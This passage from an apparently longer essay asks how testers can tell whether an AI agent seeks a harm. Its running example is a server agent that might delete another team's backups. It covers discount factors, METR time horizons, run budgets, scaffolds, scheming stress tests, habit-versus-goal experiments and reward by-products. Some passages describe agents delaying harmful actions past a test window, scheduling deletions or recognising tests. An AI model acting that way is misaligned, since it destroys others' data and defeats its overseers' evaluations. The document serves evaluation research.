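
Finally, the agent has to understand how the subtasks fit together, or the formula will count poor planning as a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues found little sign of this problem in the logs, where the models nearly always identified the right approach to the larger tasks. But the researchers had to add a hint to three of the four tasks before all the models reliably recognized that their first arrangement might not be the best.

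*Beyond the Leaderboard* treats difficulty in combining steps as a separate weakness, because agents that get most of their individual steps right often fail the whole task. This could explain why GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built so well on request but no better than the others in the larger task. It is a less convincing explanation for the missing measurements, because a second reading of a block requires the same skills as the first, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had already worked out that it should take one. But on the server, combining the pieces may be the hardest part. The agent has to realise by itself that it could use a line in the copying log, the address of an archive machine and a script with the right permissions together to destroy the data.

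### Goals that are out of reach

At the extreme, an agent may want something it cannot bring about. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that observers then cannot tell from its behaviour whether it has the goal. They mainly criticise a measure that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example of a mouse and a piece of cheese, the measure records how much better an observer can predict the mouse's moves by assuming it is after the cheese than by assuming it moves at random. If the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

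Rajcic and Søgaard remove the cheese, which makes every path as good as every other and a mouse that pursues cheese indistinguishable from one that wanders about. They get the same result when they replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, or the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. The server example has an equivalent of each case. The second copy may not exist, the agent may have no connection to the machine that holds it, or the disk it sits on may be about to fail whatever anyone does.

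MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure gives a score of 0 for any goal that an agent cannot affect. They consider this a virtue, and it is one for prediction, because attributing such a goal to an agent does not help predict what it will do. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a case, so an agent with the goal and an agent without it get the same score. Both points are correct, but it would be a mistake to treat the 0 as evidence of what the agent wants.

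Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the formula of Everitt and colleagues could in theory deal with these cases, because it compares an agent with what its own abilities permit. If the agent has no connection to the archive machine, its return at full use of ability is the same as its random return, and the formula divides zero by zero. It yields no score, which is the right outcome for a test that could not have detected anything. But this protects the administrator only if he knows that the machine is out of reach. If he wrongly believes that the agent could have got there, he will calculate a goal-directedness of 0 and take it for a real result. (Rajcic and Søgaard go on to deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because it is so hard to say whether a mouse wants this cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger.)

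The argument is weaker if the tester looks at attempts as well as results. A mouse that expects cheese in an empty grid will probably search the corners before it gives up, and a server agent that does not know the connection is missing may try repeatedly to log in. These attempts don't affect the data, but they appear in the log, and an agent that only wanted disk space would have had little reason to make them. An agent that knows the copy is out of reach also has no reason to try, so the administrator has to put the copy back within reach to learn anything about that agent.

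## How can a short horizon or the test set-up hide it?

An agent may have the skill to delete the second copy and access to the machine that holds it, and still leave it alone because of a time limit. It may care only about results that come soon. It may care about distant results but fail to stay on track in any task that takes more than an hour. Or it may have neither weakness, but the tester stops the run after fifty steps. People use the word "horizon" for all three limits, but removing one does not remove the others.

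### A loss that comes too late

Suppose the agent cannot delete the second copy directly, but can shorten the time the archive machine keeps it. The agent makes that change now, and the other team loses its data at the next scheduled clean-up.

Economists and computer scientists usually describe an agent's patience with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. For every step the agent has to wait for a result, it multiplies the result's value by that number. It takes a detour only if what remains is more than the detour costs:

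> value × (discount factor)^(steps to wait) > cost

Suppose the loss is worth 10 to the agent, changing the setting carries a penalty of 3, and the agent's discount factor is 0.9 per step. If the clean-up is 5 steps away, the loss is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or 5.9, so the agent changes the setting. If the clean-up is 12 steps away, the loss is worth only 2.8, so the agent leaves the setting alone. The agent wants the loss equally in both cases, but a tester who happened to schedule the clean-up 12 steps away would see no sign that it had any interest in the data.

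The longest wait that the agent will accept depends heavily on its patience:

| Discount factor | Longest wait at which the agent still takes the detour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step |
| 0.8 | 5 steps |
| 0.9 | 11 steps |
| 0.99 | 119 steps |

The timing of the agent's effort also matters. If the detour's penalty of 3 came at the same time as the clean-up, 12 steps away, the agent would discount that too, to about 0.85, and the detour would be worth taking. A test is therefore most likely to miss an impatient agent's pursuit of a harm when the effort comes first and the harm much later.

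An agent can behave the same way without being impatient. If it believes that at every step there is a 10% chance of somebody shutting it down and undoing its work, it gives itself only a 28% chance of getting through 12 steps. A loss worth 10 is then worth 2.8 to it on average, as before.

These sums describe an agent's choices, but a language model need not calculate them. Engineers who train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, often choose a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count towards the training score. The trained agent may not weigh later results in the same way, so a tester who needs to know how much weight it gives them has to measure it.

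### Tasks that are too long

A patient agent may still be unable to finish a long task. The best-known measure of this limit is the *50% time horizon*, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

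METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works, since agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

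METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as separate one-hour tasks, because many people could solve them at the same time. Searching a thousand folders on the server for a copy would likewise be a short task repeated many times. Working out how the archive's scripts, keys and permissions fit together would be a long task, because each discovery affects what to try next.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because success declines only gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and halving a task's length doubles its odds of success. At 12 hours, the odds are 1 to 1. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which takes two halvings, so the 80% horizon is 3 hours. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is about 7 minutes. If success declined more gradually, with each halving multiplying the odds by only 1.5,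 the 80% horizon would be a little over an hour. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

A tester can apply this to a harm by asking how long the detour would take a human expert. The table uses the invented 12-hour model, with odds that double at each halving. It keeps the 30% starting probability and 2% false alarm rate from the earlier server test, and assumes that an agent that wants the loss always tries to cause it.

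| Human time for the detour | Chance that the agent completes it | Probability of a sought harm after one null result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 1% |
| 3 hours | 80% | 8% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 18% |
| 48 hours | 20% | 26% |

Repeating the test helps less than these percentages suggest. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A harm test is often one task run many times. Suppose that a 12-hour detour is equally likely to belong to each of these groups, and that the agent succeeds half the time in the mixed group. One null result lowers the probability that the harm was sought from 30% to 18%, but ten lower it only to about 13% (again with fixed false alarms),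 because the agent may never manage this detour.

### How long a task can current models complete?

Recent horizons are long but very uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

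In January, METR (2026) tried to extend the upper end of its task set by raising the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Since May, the chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) credits the main figures to the news site The Information: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and the length of tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

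The human times in the new set are mostly estimates, because measured ones are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis.

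Multiplying the time a task takes a human by a given factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lengthening a detour on the server from 5 minutes to 20 might hardly make it harder, so the steady halving assumed in the table is only a rough guide.

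Agents succeed less often on work that is messier than METR's original tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do in practice. Faisal reports Naam's calculation that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates that extend METR's trend are 33 to 41 times as long.

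The tidiness of METR's tasks matters for harm tests too. *Against the METR graph*, a hostile critique by Witkin, quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. According to that list, a computer can score every task, none involves another autonomous agent, and few require the model to use resources sparingly or penalise it for mistakes. An agent trying to get past an administrator has an opponent, and three wrong passwords may lock its account. METR's horizon therefore probably overstates how long a detour the agent could manage in that situation. The overstatement may be smaller than on OpenAI's research tasks, though, because METR's set includes cybersecurity and an agent can check for itself whether a file has gone.

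### Budgets and the length of a run

The tester decides how long a run lasts, usually by limiting the agent's steps or its *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose the limit is 50 steps and freeing the disk takes 30. An agent that needs another 25 to deal with the second copy will run out of steps, or won't start on the copy if it can see the limit. METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens. People who test for harm should do the same, and treat a run that hit the limit before the agent finished as an incomplete test.

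A larger budget helps only an agent that can use it. METR examined this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models each started from the contest's 78th record, set in March 2026, and could spend up to $10,000 a run. At different levels of spending, METR compared each model's progress with that of human contributors, who need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

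The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that humans become the better value at a budget between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The human costs are very uncertain and the contest is a single task, but the difference between models is still informative. If agents on the server resembled GPT-5 in the speedrun, the administrator could multiply their budget and still see no pursuit. If they were more like Opus 4.8, whether he saw any pursuit could depend on the size of the budget.

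A short run can also miss an agent that is willing to wait. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of deleting the copy now and a 90% chance in 50 steps, when the administrator will have gone home. If the agent values the loss of the copy at 10, acting now has an expected value of 4.0. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth 5.4, so the agent waits. With a factor of 0.9, waiting is worth less than 0.1, so the agent acts at once. A 40-step test will often expose the impatient agent, but it will end before the patient one does anything suspicious. The patient agent might also schedule the deletion for the following week, in which case a tester who wipes the server at the end of the run would never see it.

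### Memory, tools, permissions and instructions

Other limits come from the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a budget of steps. Many scaffolds shorten or clear the transcript when it grows too long. If the agent learns at step 10 that a second copy exists, and the scaffold later replaces the transcript with a summary of its progress on the disk, the agent may continue without knowing that anything is left to delete. Restoring the server between runs has a similar effect, because it removes any notes the agent left for itself. In the UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs, some agents found and used material left over from earlier runs.

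A missing tool can make every run fail, but simulated tools cause a less obvious problem. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that an agent's users do not share), has GPT-4o make up each tool's output from the tool's description and the agent's input. Using the same simulator for every model helps keep the comparison fair. But when an agent tries something nobody planned for, GPT-4o may invent an error message that blocks it, even if a real server would have allowed it.

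Narrow permissions may prevent even an attempt, since an agent that knows it can't reach the copy has no reason to try. The absence of an attempt is reassuring if the operator plans to use the agent with exactly those permissions, but it is very little evidence of what the agent would do if a colleague later gave it an administrator's account.

Instructions can have the same effect without any technical barrier. If the administrator tells the agent to finish as soon as 200 gigabytes are free, an obedient agent stops before it has looked at the archive machine. If he tells it to leave that machine alone, it may obey even if the loss is one of its goals. He has then learned that the instruction worked, which is useful, but he can't assume the agent would behave as well without it.

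Telling the agent to pursue the harm has the opposite drawback, because success then shows skill but not inclination. *SchemeArena* separately examines how readily agents scheme of their own accord, how well they scheme with guidance, and whether knowing about monitoring suppresses scheming. Its models include Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, o1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all well behind the current best. Varying one condition at a time for the same model is the right approach, because a difference in behaviour then points to the condition that changed.

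The effect of a scaffold is hard to isolate when other parts of the test change with it. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it also moved to different evaluation software, and its estimates for the 14 models it remeasured changed somewhat. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the change came from the software. For new models, METR first tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. A harm tester who skips this step may mistake failures caused by a badly fitted scaffold for evidence that the model was not pursuing the harm.

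A system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

### This system, in this set-up, for this long

Testers should state the set-up as part of any claim they make, because the results depend on it. METR (2026) does this in its summary of the tests it ran on Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released the model. METR lists its five tasks and its 10 business days of access, and says that it does not attempt to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties.

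After a series of null results, the administrator could similarly report that "in twenty runs of up to 50 steps, with an account that could delete files on the archive machine and no instruction to leave them alone, this agent neither deleted the second copy nor tried to." That supports a prediction about the same agent doing similar work with the same tools, permissions and time. He would need further evidence to draw conclusions about an agent that runs for a week or keeps notes between sessions.

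He would also need to test the agent's successors. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models' 50% horizon will be eight times as long as today's in about eleven months, and they will complete a detour of that length about half the time. An operator who replaces the model by then but relies on the old test result will be assuming a limit that may no longer exist.

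## How can a learned habit look like pursuit of harm?

Suppose the administrator gives the server agent an almost empty disk and asks it to make sure 200 gigabytes are free. That much space is already free, but the agent deletes a folder of ".bak" files anyway. The next day he puts another folder of ".bak" files on the disk, and the agent deletes that one too. It cannot have needed the space, so it seems to have been trying to destroy the data.

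An agent with a *learned habit* would do the same. In a learned habit, a cue triggers a response because that response was rewarded in the past, regardless of what it causes now.

### How reward stamps in a response

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely after it earns a good score. Suppose the agent trained on crowded disks, where deleting ".bak" files scored well because they were large and nobody needed them. At first, the agent has a 10% chance of deleting each such file it sees, and each rewarded deletion closes a tenth of the gap between that probability and 100%. The probability is 69% after 10 rewarded deletions and 89% after 20.

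The numbers are invented, and real training adjusts a great many quantities at once. But the calculation uses only the cue, the action and the score. It doesn't use the reason for the score, which was that the deletion made room, so the response can outlast the reason. (Harms that still come with a reward are a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

Training by reward can also produce an agent that keeps track of results, which Richens and Everitt proved an agent must do to cope with a wide range of changes. But if every training disk was full and every ".bak" file was expendable, an agent that deletes these files on sight scores as well as one that first checks the free space and asks who owns them.

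On the server, a habit can look a lot like determination. It persists because the agent never checks the outcome. A rat gradually stops pressing a lever that gives it nothing, but a language model normally doesn't change between runs once its developers have finished training it, so a pointless habit does not wear off. The habit also recurs wherever its cue appears. If the administrator leaves the second copy in a folder that the agent happens to list, the agent deletes it, just as an agent that wanted the loss would.

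A learned habit may also persist through small obstacles. A file called "data.bak.old" may be similar enough to the original cue to trigger the same response. One response can also produce the cue for the next. For example, an agent sees a ".bak" file and tries to delete it. The server refuses, which triggers a command to change the file's permissions. The new permissions then trigger the delete command again. To someone reading the log, the agent would appear to be working its way past a lock, but each step could be a stock response from training.

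A chain like this breaks when the next step calls for something new. The agent could destroy the copy by shortening how long the archive machine keeps it, but it would have to work out what that setting does, with no ".bak" file to prompt it. An agent that is trying to cause the loss may also fail at this step, though.

### Rats and spoiled pellets

Psychologists have the same difficulty with rats. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets seems to press to get them, but the sight of the lever might simply trigger the movement. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) tested this by making the food less valuable to the rat, then checking whether it pressed less. This method is now known as *outcome devaluation*.

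Experimenters first trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then they fed the rats pellets and gave them injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets than a comparison group whose illness had not been paired with the pellets. Other experimenters use a gentler method and let the rat eat its fill.

The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers food. If it did, the rat could learn that pressing now leads to nasty food, and even a pure habit would weaken. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that the change in value should directly affect the pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces pellets and can judge the pellets by its current needs. So if a rat presses less for spoiled food than for food it still likes, it has been pressing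 at least partly to get the food.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they have learned to avoid. Adams reported in 1982 that after much longer training they kept pressing. Psychologists took this as evidence of a habit. If spoiling the pellets doesn't change the pressing, the prospect of a pellet can't be driving it. The lever and the chamber must trigger the movement directly, because reward has linked the movement to them. On the usual theory, a goal-directed system controls the action at first and a habit system gradually takes over. Brain lesion experiments support the idea that rodents have both systems.

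The empty disk is also a devaluation test, because it makes extra free space worthless. If the agent still deletes the ".bak" files, it isn't doing so to free space, but it could still want the other team to lose its data. To devalue that loss as well, the administrator would need ".bak" files that contain only zeros and an agent that knows this. If the agent deletes them anyway, it isn't doing so to make the other team lose data.

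### Another null result

The experimenter lowered the value of the food, and when the rat kept pressing as before, he concluded that it was acting out of habit and had no goal. This null result is strong evidence of habit only if a rat that was pressing for the food would have pressed less.

It might not have for several reasons. The illness may have put the rat off the pellets only slightly, or the rat may have learned to dislike them in its home cage without carrying the dislike over to the chamber with the lever. Rats also seem to learn a food's new value largely by eating it, so a rat that has not tasted the pellets since it fell ill may go back to the lever expecting them to be good.

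Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that failed attempts to devalue a reward have misled researchers who study people. Two earlier teams had trained participants to press keys for snacks, let them eat one snack until they were full, and found that most of them kept pressing for it. Both teams concluded that a single day of training was enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many participants still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat what they earned and could save it for later. Some may have thought that more snacks meant a better performance, and others may have pressed out of boredom.

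The experimenters therefore replaced the snacks with money. Their 107 students pressed keys to collect diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount. One group trained for one day, and the other trained for three days and completed six times as many blocks of trials. The experimenters then announced that one of the two items was "cursed" and would now cost money.

Of the 107 students, 71 cut back sharply on pressing for the cursed item, and most of the other 36 cut back somewhat. Longer training did not make them less flexible and may have made them more flexible. Of the 52 students with three days of training, 40 cut back sharply, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day, though this difference was barely significant.

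Students who rated the cursed item as less unpleasant also changed their behaviour less, with a correlation of 0.32. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two snack studies, they found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between how far a participant had gone off the snack and how much their pressing changed. These correlations are modest and leave most of the variation unexplained, and the team had not included the reanalysis in its registered plan. The team had also predicted a single, goal-directed group and found two. Still, at least some of the people in the earlier studies who seemed to be acting out of habit probably just wanted more snacks.

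The server test can go wrong in the same way. If the administrator mentions the free space in a message that the agent doesn't read or doesn't believe, the agent may delete the backups to make room. The administrator will then think the agent deleted them out of habit, when it was pursuing its assignment.

### Five failed attempts to create a habit

Long training is not a reliable sign that a person's behavior has become a habit, because it is surprisingly hard to turn goals into habits in people through repetition. De Wit and colleagues report that only one earlier laboratory experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had shown this effect. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce it five times between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time.

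| Task | Participants | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid an electric shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue |
| Press a pedal to avoid an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue |
| Press a key to earn snacks | 64 | 1 or 3 days (about 1,900 or 8,600 presses) |
| Press a key to earn snacks, in the Netherlands | 51 | 1 or 3 days (about 2,100 or 11,400 presses) |

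In the shock experiment, a cue on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which the participant could cancel by pressing the left pedal. The right side worked the same way. After training, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist in plain view of the participant. The response rate to the cue for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, while the response to the other cue hardly changed. Participants with 33 practice trials were not significantly worse at making this adjustment than those with two.

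The other experiments devalued the outcome by removing an earpiece, by announcing a stock market crash that turned some coins into losses, or by feeding people a snack until they wanted no more. None showed that longer training made people less sensitive to the change. In the noise experiment, the group with 48 trials differed from the group with four, which was a hint of such an effect. But the group with 96 trials did not differ from the group with four, and a real effect of practice should have been at least as strong there.

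These are null results too, and some are stronger than others. De Wit and colleagues compared how probable each experiment's data were with and without an effect of training on people's flexibility. In the two snack experiments, the data were nearly four times as probable without the effect. In the shock experiment they were only 1.8 times as probable without it, which is very weak evidence against an effect.

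The training may have been too short for a habit to form. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 18 to 254 days to form an everyday habit, with an average of 66. The set-up also matters, because rats that can choose between responses during training stay goal-directed even after long practice, and three of the five human experiments offered a choice between left and right.

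People may also form habits in these experiments and then overrule them. In the Dutch snack experiment, participants with three days of training were more likely to agree that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to do so, but their pressing followed the value of the snacks just as closely. Earlier studies found that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder persist longer than other people after devaluation, and many readers concluded that the patients form stronger habits. De Wit and colleagues think it more likely that the patients' goal-directed control is weaker. The patients may have the same habit as other people but be unable to hold it back.

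Two server agents might both have learned to delete ".bak" files on sight, but one checks the free space first and stops itself. If the administrator then lowers that agent's step limit, it may skip the check and start deleting. The administrator would see it destroy more data when it has fewer steps, and might look for a motive although only the step limit had changed.

### Looking for the habit itself

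In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2022) trace much of the difficulty in measuring habits to how they are defined. Researchers using the devaluation test class an action as a habit when they find no goal behind it. But the absence of a goal is not evidence that a cue drives the action, and there is little direct evidence that one does. Watson and colleagues still defend the framework as useful, propose better experiments, and recommend newer methods that measure different features of habits.

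One such method makes it harder for people to overrule a habit. In van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues' *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, half the participants had to hold information in memory during the test. As the team had predicted, this half more often failed to stop themselves from responding to cues for devalued outcomes than the other half did. Time pressure can have a similar effect. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which the same people gave the habitual response when they had to answer quickly but made the goal-directed choice when they had longer. These results are better evidence of habit than persistence alone, because the old response appears under particular conditions that the theory predicts.

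But a hurried person also makes ordinary mistakes, which can look like habits. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared devaluation with *remapping*, in which the correct key for a cue changes after training, and got different results from the two methods. Both tasks had only two keys, so when the correct key changed, every wrong answer fell on the old one, whether from habit or carelessness. With four keys, a random mistake falls on the old key only a third of the time, so a larger share of mistakes on that key suggests a habit.

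The other standard test reverses the link between action and result, so that responding prevents the reward. On the server, the administrator could have the system make two new copies of the data whenever somebody deletes one. An agent that wants the loss should stop once it notices the copies, while an agent acting from habit should carry on. But in people, this test has the same problem as devaluation. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report the problem in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

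So we can't take a ready-made test for habits in AI agents from psychology. But a software tester has one advantage over a psychologist, because they can restore an agent to exactly the same state and show it the same disk twice, changing only the file names.

### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a language model. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, received a grid as text and chose one move at a time. They prompted it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. They varied the grids from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floor to dense mazes, and counted how many of its moves were the best available.

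Performance fell as the grids got harder. On average, 97.3% of moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. All moves were optimal on open floor, compared with 66.6% in the densest mazes. An agent that was trying to reach the goal but had limited ability would perform this way.

Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is some evidence that the agent had not memorised particular layouts. It is weaker evidence against a habit such as favouring moves to the right, because that habit could help on some random grids and hurt on others, so its effects could cancel out on average.

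The researchers then added keys. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in every run. Next, they removed the door but left the key, which now did nothing. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. A third set had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of these runs.

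Some of these figures are less striking than they look. The agent picks up a key whenever it steps on the key's square, so part of the 17% could be accidental. The 75% is based on few moves, because about 97% of the agent's moves in those grids were optimal. Some wrong moves would also bring it closer to the key by chance. The 67.3% needs a comparison with identical grids that had no key. Arghal and colleagues ran such grids, but their table doesn't show how often the agent took the same route in them. A result as lopsided as 67 in 100 would be very unlikely if the agent had no preference between the routes and the runs were independent.

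They also report that the key lowered the agent's success rate in the two-route grids, from 75.5% to 71.4%. With about 100 runs of each kind, that gap could easily be due to chance. Together, the results suggest that the key attracted the agent, but probably not strongly and without reducing its success much.

### Habit, misreading or weak goal?

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not always suppress this association when it was irrelevant to the task. That resembles a habit, but they did not examine the model's training, and nobody has shown that training ever rewarded the model for fetching keys. The model could have learned the association from text about games. In that case, a cue would still trigger a learned response, but one that reward did not produce.

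The agent may instead have misread the task. Even when the grid had no door, the prompt included an explanation of keys and doors, an emphasized rule that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door, and a worked example with both. An agent that failed to notice the missing door would have good reason to detour for the key in pursuit of its goal. The researchers had also set the model to a low reasoning effort, because otherwise it did not finish thinking about large, dense grids, and this could have made such an oversight more likely.

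A third possibility is that the model assigned keys a small value of their own. It should then take a key that requires no extra steps and usually leave one that requires a detour. The results fit this explanation, since the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs when the route past it was just as short and in 17% when no such route existed. But a weak habit of picking up keys predicts the same pattern. The instruction to take few steps would override the habit when the two conflicted, and the habit could determine the choice when the routes were equally short. The grids also differed in difficulty, with success rates of 98.9% and 71.4%, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 17% and 67.3% is due to the detour.

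Changing the prompt could help separate these explanations. If the agent ignored the key once the prompt no longer mentioned doors, it had probably misread the task. A more direct way to devalue the key would be to tell the agent that it loses five points for picking one up, then ask it what keys do. If it answered correctly and still went out of its way for the key, a habit would be a much better explanation than a weak liking for keys. Arghal and colleagues did not report either variation, and their probes of the model's internal states used grids without keys.

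Whichever explanation is right, the agent was drawn to an object that didn't help with its assignment, and a similar attraction to ".bak" files would spoil the test with the second copy. In the original example, an indifferent agent deleted the copy by mistake or out of habit in 2% of tests. Suppose instead that a habit makes agents delete it in 17% of tests, the figure for the useless key, and that agents that want the loss have the same habit in addition to their other reasons for deleting it.

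| | Probability of a sought harm after the agent deletes the copy, with 2% false alarms | With 17% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 95% | 69% |
| Weak agent | 72% | 40% |

For the weak agent, a positive result now raises the administrator's estimate only from 30% to 40%. Storing the copy under a name that doesn't resemble a backup should prevent many of the false alarms. But it would make the copy harder to find, so the test would miss more of the agents whose goal is to destroy the data.

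## How can a harm that comes with reward look like a goal?

A learned habit can repeat a harm that no longer earns the agent anything, but often the harm still comes with *reward*, the score that training raises or that a task assigns to results. If most ways of earning a reward also destroy somebody's data, an agent that cares only about the reward will keep destroying data, even after a tester blocks the method it used last time. The agent has adapted and caused the harm again, but it may have adapted only to collect its reward.

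### By-products and means

Suppose the server agent's score depends only on how much disk space it frees, and it deletes the backups because they are large. The other team's loss is incidental because it is a by-product of earning the reward.

Now suppose the score depends on how soon the agent's own job finishes, and the agent deletes the backups so that the other team cannot restart competing jobs. In this case, the agent sought the other team's loss as a means to its own reward.

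Both agents are trying to raise a score, so saying that an agent "only wanted the reward" does not show whether it sought the harm. Showing that the harm benefited the agent is not enough either. An agent might delete the backups only to make room, without considering the other team's jobs, and then finish sooner because those jobs never restarted.

### Seven chances in nine

Consider the agent whose only goal is to free space. Suppose it can free 200 gigabytes in ten ways, eight of which delete backups that the other team needs. If it picks one at random, it has an 80% chance of deleting backups. Suppose it does delete them, and the administrator restores the server, blocks the method it used and runs the task again. Seven of the nine remaining methods delete backups, so the harm has about a 78% chance of recurring, even though deleting backups is not the agent's goal.

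Suppose also that a capable agent that wants the loss causes it again 86% of the time, the strong agent's rate in the test with the second copy. By Bayes' rule, a recurrence multiplies the odds that the agent sought the harm by 0.86 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.1, so the administrator's estimate rises from 30% to about 32%. In 1,000 such episodes, the harm would recur in 258 of the 300 where the agent sought it and in about 544 of the 700 where it did not.

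Testing a more capable agent would barely help. Even if an agent that wanted the loss always caused it, a recurrence would raise the estimate only to 36%, because indifferent agents also cause the loss often. By comparison, a positive result from the strong agent in the test with the second copy raised the estimate to 95%.

The value of a recurrence depends on how many of the rewarded methods do the harm:

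| Methods that delete backups, out of ten | Chance that an indifferent agent deletes backups again after one is blocked | Probability of a sought harm after a recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 77% |
| 5 | 44% | 45% |
| 8 | 78% | 32% |

With eight harmful methods, the administrator learns slightly more if the backups survive. An indifferent agent picks a harmless method 22% of the time, and an agent that wants the loss fails 14% of the time, so his estimate of the probability that the agent wants the loss drops to just over 21%.

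Real agents rarely pick at random, which can make the log even more misleading. If an agent always deletes the largest folder it can, and the eight largest folders hold backups, it will destroy backups every time until the administrator has blocked all eight. The log would show the agent getting past seven obstacles in a row and causing the same harm each time. To judge that log, the administrator needs to know how often an agent with no interest in the backups would have destroyed them.

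### The agent that ran past the coin

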